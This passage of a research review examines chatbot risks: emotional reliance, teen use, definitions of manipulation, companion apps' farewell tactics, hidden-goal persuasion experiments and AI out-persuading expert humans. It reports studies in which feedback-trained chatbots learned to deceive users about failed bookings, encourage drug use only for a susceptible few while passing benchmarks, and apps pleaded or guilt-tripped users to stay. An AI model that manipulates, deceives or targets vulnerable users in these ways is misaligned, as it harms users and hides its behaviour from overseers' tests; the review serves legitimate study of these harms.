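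A weekly rate is also a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, the yearly figure would stay at 0.15%, but if the people were different each week, it would approach 8%. Crises often pass, so the yearly figure for suicidal intent is probably well above the weekly one. Attachment tends to last longer, so its yearly figure may be closer to 0.15%.

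OpenAI said an update to GPT-5 produced about 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in conversations showing emotional reliance, and 65% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. In difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, its automated graders rated 97% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the standards and the tests. The clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable, so a score near 100% partly depends on whose judgement OpenAI chose to follow.

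OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), an update published in May, gave no new estimates of how many users were affected. It described safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. A request that looks harmless on its own may look different in light of a message from the previous day. OpenAI reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in its internal tests. Without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The update covered harm to oneself and others, but not emotional attachment.

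### Children and adolescents

Chu and colleagues cite a survey in which 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly, defined as at least a few times a month. Other surveys, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, suggest lower use of chatbots for personal matters, with 16% of US teenagers using them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted, since trying a companion once out of curiosity is very different from turning to it when upset.

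The trials described above studied adults and university students, so their reassuring average results may not apply to a 13-year-old. Adolescents are still learning how to make friends, disagree with them and make up afterwards. A chatbot that always responds patiently gives them little practice at this, and a month-long trial would be too short to show the harm. But a shy teenager might also rehearse a conversation with a chatbot and then have it with a classmate, as the adults in Dunn's experiment did.

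The most serious known cases involve deaths. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that he had become deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrawn from offline activities. A single case can't show how much a chatbot contributed or how often this happens, but it shows why an average across all users is a poor guide to teenagers' safety. OpenAI's percentages do not separate teenagers from adults. Publishing them by age group would be a simple way to check whether younger users show signs of crisis or attachment more often.

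### Effects of emotional responsiveness, voice and memory on expected harm

Emotional responsiveness in chatbots probably increases both the number of people who form relationships with them and the chance that a relationship goes wrong. Kirk and colleagues found a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, which should increase the number of relationships over time. Their evidence that relationships become more likely to go wrong is weaker, because the pattern they found, in which users wanted the chatbot more but liked it less, may not indicate dependence. They also found greater sadness when conversations ended, which is relevant to how much losing the chatbot would harm a user.

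They did not measure c, the chance that someone catches the problem in time. c would fall if a user saw less of the friends and relatives who might notice that she was struggling. Zhang and colleagues found a small link between chatbot use and less time with other people, but could not establish which came first. Some companion apps also use tactics to keep users from leaving, which could raise q in ways that would not show up in a trial of a well-supervised research chatbot.

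Voice had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use in the MIT and OpenAI trial, so there is little reason to assume that it raises the risk to each user. It could still increase the number of users by making companions available to people who find typing difficult, but the trial was not designed to test this.

The effects of memory on attachment were mostly too small to detect in Kirk and colleagues' trial, although participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them. One likely reason is that warm chatbots seemed to know their users even when they had no memory of them. The trial also lasted only four weeks, a short time to build up a shared past, so it can't show how much worse it is to lose a companion that remembers five years of conversations. The only measurements of whether memory helps a chatbot recognise a developing crisis come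 from OpenAI's internal tests of safety summaries. They suggest that it can, but the company designed the test conversations to imitate high-risk situations.

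## Manipulation that training, product design or instructions produce

A companion app earns more if a user stays for another ten minutes, and preference training favours replies that users like. Either incentive can lead a chatbot to influence people by bypassing their judgement, even if no employee asks for this. An operator can also cause such manipulation by giving the chatbot a goal that the user doesn't know about.

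### How manipulation differs from other influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to worsen the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Coercion falls outside this definition of persuasion because it relies on threats or other incentives that the person can't realistically resist.

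Suppose an operator wants a chatbot to talk a woman out of taking a flight. Telling her truthfully that a storm will probably delay it would be rational persuasion. The chatbot could instead manipulate her by listing recent plane crashes, an example that *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses to show that true statements can manipulate. Telling her falsely that the airline had cancelled the flight would be deception, and threatening to publish her private messages would be coercion.

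Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames a client about his body. Some emotional appeals are hard to classify. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking give most smokers no new information, but many people would hesitate to call them manipulative.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong that a manipulative method does to someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows if the method succeeds and the new belief or decision is bad for that person. If the woman reads the list of crashes and flies anyway, she has suffered only process harm, but if she stays at home and misses her sister's wedding, she has suffered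 both. The distinction also matters in law, because the EU AI Act bans manipulative systems only where significant harm results or is likely.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, and nobody knows whether chatbots have intent. In the earlier example, a wellness subscription's chatbot learned to encourage a woman's distrust of her surgery because this won renewals. If manipulation requires intent, nobody can say whether that chatbot manipulated her.

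Many accounts of manipulation require intent. Susser and colleagues, quoted by Carroll and colleagues, define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting their vulnerabilities. By this standard the company did not manipulate the woman, because nobody there meant to exploit her distrust. Baron's looser account requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. The company aimed for renewals and didn't check how its chatbot was winning them, so on Baron's account it probably did manipulate her.

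The chatbot itself might have intentions in a weaker sense. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Ashton's stricter test requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. The wellness chatbot could have sent other messages, but it would probably fail this test because it may never see who renews. The company processes those figures separately during training. Foresight is even harder to check, since researchers can't yet reliably read a model's expectations from its internal numbers. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests avoiding the problem by attributing intent to an AI system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the foreseeable effects.

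Other accounts are based on incentives. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. The wellness chatbot had one, because distrustful users renewed more often and training rewarded renewals. An outsider who knew how the company trained the chatbot could establish this without deciding whether the chatbot has a mind. But an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since training may never produce the behaviour that would be rewarded. Chatbots can also manipulate without any incentive, for example by imitating scheming characters in the novels they trained on.

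El-Sayed and colleagues instead define manipulative replies by their likely effect on the user's reasoning, without mentioning intent. Under this definition, whether the chatbot's messages are manipulative depends on their content. If the surgery usually returns the woman's calls, the hints are manipulative because they misrepresent it. If the surgery has ignored her last three calls and the chatbot points this out plainly, that is rational persuasion, even though the company profits from it.

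A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can be too broad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that does something manipulative once while trying out actions at random, and they think it odd to treat this accident like a consistent pattern. If the definition requires intent, however, a developer could nearly always deny that its product manipulates people, because there is no agreed way to measure a machine's intent.

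Whether manipulation must be covert is also disputed. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that guilt trips are a standard example of manipulation, even though the victim can often see clearly what is happening. Carroll and colleagues would say that someone who notices the pressure and doesn't accept it is being coerced, but "coercion" seems a strong word for an app message meant to make the user feel guilty.

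When testing chatbots for manipulation, the most practical criterion is the effect on reasoning, because testers can read replies but not the intentions behind them. Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberately subverting someone's reasoning, but in effect they use this criterion, since they count manipulative techniques in the chatbot's replies regardless of what produced them. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and how to prevent the manipulation from happening again.

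### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Ordinary users' approval is a free source of feedback for training chatbots, and it reflects what customers like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on such feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their test conversations. Another language model simulated the users and their ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

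The researchers chose situations in which users might approve of a bad reply. Some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and gave a thumbs up if they got it. Others asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged the drug use and claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers ran a version in which only some users did. The background notes for these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in their conversations and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the notes did not describe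 the susceptible users as gullible.

The earlier formula for preference training suggests why such a small minority is enough. In that formula, the reward changes the odds of each reply separately for each kind of conversation. If something in the text distinguishes susceptible users, the other 98% of conversations don't dilute the effect, and the model earns the highest average reward by treating the two groups differently. A smaller group provides fewer training examples, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened as the group shrank.

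When the researchers ran the trained chatbots through standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the scores often did not change. When 2% of users were susceptible, they could find no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model. A general test is unlikely to include the details that set off the harmful replies.

Two remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data, even when they made up three quarters of it, did little to reduce harmful replies to users seeking encouragement. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer might wrongly conclude that it had worked. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but the booking chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to discouraging users from travelling, for instance by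 asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The researchers also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. This reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. Under a definition that requires planning, this looks like evidence of intent. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrived at a reply, and training may just have taught this model to produce excuses.

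The models were small even for 2024, and all the users were simulated. Running the experiment on real people would have meant encouraging some of them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

Later evidence is consistent with part of this account: OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update and users' ratings of Claude conversations suggest that approval from real users can reward bad replies. Neither shows a released chatbot singling out vulnerable users for worse treatment, so the evidence for that behavior still comes from simulations.

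### How companion apps respond when a user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot, so its operator can tell that they are about to leave more easily than a website's operator can. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections. The rate could exceed half in conversations with many messages, so the most engaged users are also the most likely to announce that they are leaving.

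The researchers then tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and noted which ones used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving.

| App | Farewells that met with an emotional tactic |
|---|---|
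| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer without the user or described physically holding the user back.

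Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues take the absence of the tactics in Flourish as support for their view that the pursuit of retention explains them. That seems plausible, but one app is a very small comparison group, and the replies alone don't reveal their cause. A company may have written the tactic into the app's instructions, or training may have rewarded it. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character described as a possessive boyfriend may plead with the user because the role calls for it.

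To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

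| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
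| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did, but not because they were enjoying themselves. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and had no effect on enjoyment. The tactic worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so it doesn't require people to be attached to the chatbot.

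The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to one of the tactics. About three quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. One participant, after several emotional pleas, reassured Jessie that she had been more than enough. People seem to be as polite when leaving a chatbot as they would be with a person, and each polite reply gives the chatbot another chance to keep them in the conversation.

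The experiment tested the tactics under fairly favourable conditions. Participants had set the time aside and were leaving because the researchers told them to, so most of them probably had nothing urgent to do. The longest average delay was 82 seconds more than with the neutral farewell, and someone in a hurry might have ignored the hook altogether. Losing a minute once is also trivial. The process harm is clearer, because the chatbot used a person's curiosity or manners against her stated decision to leave. Its importance depends on how often this happens to the same person and whether she loses sleep as a result.

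De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure how often real users encounter these tactics, but their figures allow a rough guess. If users say farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations and chatbots respond to 37.4% of farewells with a tactic, then users encounter a tactic in about 4% to 9% of conversations. The farewell rates come from different chatbots than the five that used the tactics, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

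Claiming to need the user or refusing to let her go made people much more likely to say they would quit the app. The most effective tactic, promising one more thing, did not have this effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. These ratings suggest that a company that tested several replies and kept whichever increased use without increasing cancellations would tend to choose that promise, even if nobody there decided to manipulate anyone or read the message.

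### A chatbot with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested what happens when someone gives a chatbot a goal and hides it from the user. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the United States and India), with 10,101 participants in total. The chatbot was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

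In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice with a chatbot that had a hidden goal of promoting one fund. After at least five exchanges, they divided the money again. Finally, they could stake a small real bonus on their chosen strategy or keep it. Participants in the public policy experiments gave their view of a proposed policy and could later donate part of their bonus to a campaign. Those in the health experiments compared two invented supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

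The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. Under explicit steering, they told the chatbot to pursue its goal using particular manipulative techniques. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The third group read a set of cards instead of talking to a chatbot. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments compare two forms of one-sided influence and don't show how people would have responded to balanced information.

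Non-explicit steering is the more revealing condition because an operator who only tells a chatbot to promote a particular fund could get manipulation without expecting it. An operator who orders the chatbot to manipulate customers is plainly exploiting them on purpose.

The table shows the share of people who responded in each way, calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who at first disagreed with the goal. "Became much surer" covers people who at first agreed or were neutral, and means that they moved at least halfway from their starting position to complete agreement.

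| Subject and response | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: became much surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy: donated bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became much surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
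| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became much surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: spent bonus money on a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot influenced people most in finance, where every difference in the table between the chatbot and the cards is statistically significant. In public policy, it changed more people's minds than the cards did, and 39% to 40% of chatbot users agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of people who read the cards. The small increase in donations could be due to chance.

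The results for health were different. Under non-explicit steering, half of the people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement, or had no preference, became much surer after talking to the chatbot, but a larger share did so after reading the cards. The cards were unusually effective in health, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on medical topics may have made it duller to talk to.

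Results also varied between countries, especially between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take a further step in the policy and health experiments, but fewer of them became much surer of their views. A company that tested its chatbot only in Britain or the United States could easily misjudge its effect in India.

These figures measure persuasion in general, so they aren't rates of successful manipulation. A participant might have changed her mind because of a guilt trip or a good argument, and chatbots can persuade people with accurate information alone. In finance, a conversation may also have helped people understand the funds better than a set of cards could.

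The stakes were deliberately low, since it would be unethical to talk people into real losses. The funds and supplements did not exist, and the bonuses were worth a few dollars at most. People might resist harder when their savings are at risk. The policy experiments barred participants from leaving the browser window, which kept them from discovering that the campaign groups were fictitious but also from checking what the chatbot told them. Each person had only one text conversation, with a chatbot they had no reason to care about. The results are therefore little guide to what a chatbot with a hidden goal could achieve if it had been someone's companion for several years.

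### Why propensity and efficacy need separate tests

Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. Propensity corresponds roughly to process harm and efficacy to outcome harm. If propensity predicted efficacy, a developer could count techniques in transcripts instead of running expensive experiments with people.

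Akbulut and colleagues checked this in public policy, the only subject in which they measured how often the chatbot used manipulative techniques with real participants. They used a language model to search the chatbot's replies for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two kinds of steering changed participants' minds at nearly the same rate. The difference was not statistically significant, though the experiments were too small to rule out an advantage of several percentage points for explicit steering.

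The technique also seems to matter. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it disparaged an opposing group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may, for instance, have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

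Even the lower rate of 8.8% means many people encountered manipulation. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a manipulative technique, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because techniques are likely to cluster in certain conversations, but it must be well above zero, even though the chatbot had instructions not to deceive anyone.

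The count is also uncertain. The language model that identified the techniques was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but only 57% of difficult ones. Experts agreed with the model only slightly on the difficult examples, and they did not agree with untrained people at all. In simulated conversations where the chatbot only helped someone to decide, the language model flagged 1.9% of replies, so false alarms on ordinary text seem uncommon.

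Either measure could mislead on its own, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one chatbot manipulates people in 30% of conversations and changes 5% of those people's decisions for the worse, while another manipulates people in 9% of conversations and changes 20% of their decisions for the worse. The first does over three times as much process harm, but the second does slightly more outcome harm, because it causes bad decisions in 1.8% of all conversations compared with 1.5% for the first. A developer choosing which one to release would pick the second if it considered only propensity, and the first if it considered only decisions.

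Many benchmarks replace the user with a language model or leave the user out entirely. When Akbulut and colleagues used simulated participants, 64.5% of the chatbot's replies contained manipulative techniques under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, about twice the rates with real people. They attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Some of it may also be because they prompted the chatbot more aggressively in the simulations than would have been acceptable with real people.

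A simulated user can therefore give a poor estimate of propensity, and it gives no direct evidence of efficacy because no person's mind has changed. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how well six models could identify harmful replies in a set of 401 examples. The models were worst at recognising replies that undermine a person's autonomy, with an average accuracy of 71.4%. A model that recognises every manipulative reply could still manipulate users itself, for example by pleading with them to stay when they say goodbye.

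Simulated users remain useful for finding behaviour that would be dangerous to test on people. De Freitas and colleagues used them to find out what companion apps say, then tested the same lines on real participants. Doing both gives a much better idea of the risk than either step alone and costs far less than asking thousands of people to talk to every app.

### Effects of tailoring and emotional responsiveness on expected harm

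Tailoring can raise q, the chance that a conversation goes wrong, for a few people while hardly changing the average. It also lowers c, the chance that someone catches the problem. A relative who tries the same chatbot may get excellent advice and conclude that the user is exaggerating. A developer's tests can miss the problem for the same reason. If 1 conversation in 100 concerns a harmful temptation and 2% of those users are susceptible, the chatbot will mistreat someone in 1 conversation in 5,000. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have about an 82% chance of containing no example.

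The severity, s, could also rise if the users who reward bad advice are the ones it can hurt most. Williams and colleagues' simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs, and a real person who rewarded that encouragement might well be struggling with an addiction. Developers could look for this by checking conversations that users rated highly, especially on sensitive subjects, instead of a random sample.

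The evidence on emotional responsiveness is more mixed. Emotional responsiveness probably increases exposure, because a chatbot that responds emotionally when people say goodbye keeps them talking and has more opportunities to influence them. If N counts conversations, some of this increase will appear as a higher q, because each conversation is longer. But the most effective tactic for keeping people talking in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments relied on curiosity, and guilt did not explain why people stayed. Appeals to guilt were also associated with less success in the DeepMind experiments.

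All these participants were talking to a stranger. A plea not to leave might be much more persuasive from a companion that someone has confided in every evening for a year, but neither study tested a relationship that long.

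## Deliberate persuasion in politics, fundraising and commerce

A campaign, charity or shop can have a chatbot argue for a chosen position with anyone who will talk to it. Much of this is ordinary advocacy, but some is deliberate exploitation.

Newer AI models have out-persuaded people who persuade for a living. A few years ago, language models seemed most useful to campaigns for producing content of roughly human quality quickly and cheaply. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites research in which messages written by GPT-3 raised US voters' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2% to 4%.

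### Contests with expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of increasingly skilled people. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

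In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of people moved participants compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

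| Human persuaders | Experiment | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 crowd workers | 1 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 1 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 2 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Estimating the AI's effect separately in each experiment gives it a lead over the debaters of 6.0 points instead of 4.6.

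For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages and used more facts, but their improvement of 1.0 point could be due to chance. The best individual result was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average.

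The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of people.

The conditions favored the AI in some ways. Debaters and canvassers are used to speaking, but here they had to type. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which also stopped people from reusing prepared answers. Everyone was also talking to a stranger, and a friend or family doctor, whom the listener already trusts, might be much harder for the AI to beat.

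### How throughput helps

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Over a median of six replies per conversation, this comes to about 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from a debater.

To test whether this difference in throughput explained the AI's lead, the researchers made the AI write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants stayed in these slower conversations for as many turns as before, so early departures do not explain the result.

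Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput helps mainly by letting the AI use more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants also rated the restricted AI lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much it taught them. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

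The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new total of about 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters used each fact better, or long, instant replies may help in some other way, such as by giving the reader less chance to think of objections. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

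An AI service could also hold 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes at once. People would need about 2,333 hours to hold them, more than a year's full-time work for one person. This would cost about £327,000 at the £140 an hour that the researchers paid the canvassers, and £28,000 even at the crowd workers' £12 an hour. But the listeners would still have to spend 2,333 hours in total, and AI does not make that time easier to obtain.

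### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. The models shifted participants' views by an average of 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added to that shift.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
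| Holding a conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of reading a 200-word message it wrote | 3.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
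| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size. They differ in post-training, the training, including preference training, that a model receives after it has learned to predict text. A company could therefore make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive with an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to.

Choosing between drafts works much like preference training, except that the second model predicts changes of opinion instead of approval. The researchers trained it on 56,283 persuasive conversations. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a campaign or a hostile government could use one without any company's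 safeguards. The same method added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

Facts were more persuasive than psychological techniques. For example, a model told to appeal to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as possible.

### The cost in accuracy

Across all these conversations, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.

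The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise the effect to 15.9 points. The chatbot would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, with 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. The listener would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that needs 25 facts about a minor policy may run out of accurate ones and continue with inaccurate ones. If so, a developer could remove many of the falsehoods without making the model much less persuasive, and someone who only wants to win has little reason to lie on purpose.

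Someone who only wants to win has little reason to check the facts either, because listeners rarely notice errors. In the contests with experts, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Some of the newer models in those contests were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

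### Conflicting results on personalisation

Political campaigns tailored messages to individuals long before chatbots. The practice became notorious after the firm Cambridge Analytica collected data from 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements in 2016. A language model could write a different message for every voter, so many people expected tailoring to be its greatest strength.

In the largest test of tailored messages, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model each person's initial opinion and reasons, and also trained models using details such as age and party. Tailoring added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

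Other studies have found larger benefits. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters when it had demographic information about their opponent. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people were willing to donate more to politicians whose messages matched their own ideology. The effect was about $2 out of $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal they were.

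The findings may conflict partly because studies compare tailored messages with different alternatives. The ideology experiment compared liberal messages with conservative ones, so its result combined the benefit of a good match with the harm of a bad one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) separated these effects in two studies of donation appeals. Messages tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages did better than generic ones in only one study. A campaign with poor data could therefore lose support by tailoring its messages.

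A chatbot can also do some tailoring in conversation without any personal data. If a voter says she opposes a new railway because of the noise, a chatbot that knows nothing else about her can respond to that objection. Knowing her age and party might add little. This would explain why profiles help less in a conversation than campaigners expected, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

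None of these experiments used a chatbot that had talked with a participant for months. They also measured an average benefit, which can hide a large effect on a few people, as in the simulations where a chatbot learned to treat 2% of users differently. And they tested what to say to people but not how to choose whom to approach, which might be where personal data is most useful.

Using a warmer style is no more reliable a way to persuade people than using a profile of them. *Sensed but Not Told* also describes experiments that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charity. These variations changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated.

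### Donations and petitions

People may change their survey answers without changing their behaviour, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children. Each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, to an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After the conversation, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it.

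Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers by 6.6p. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective compares these increases, not the total amounts raised. If the control group had given 40p on average, for example, the canvassers would have raised 46.6p per person and the AI 61.3p, or about 1.3 times as much.

The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is much better established, at 14.7p with a confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. Most of this difference came from donors giving more. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points compared with the canvassers.

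AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with the AI increased signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

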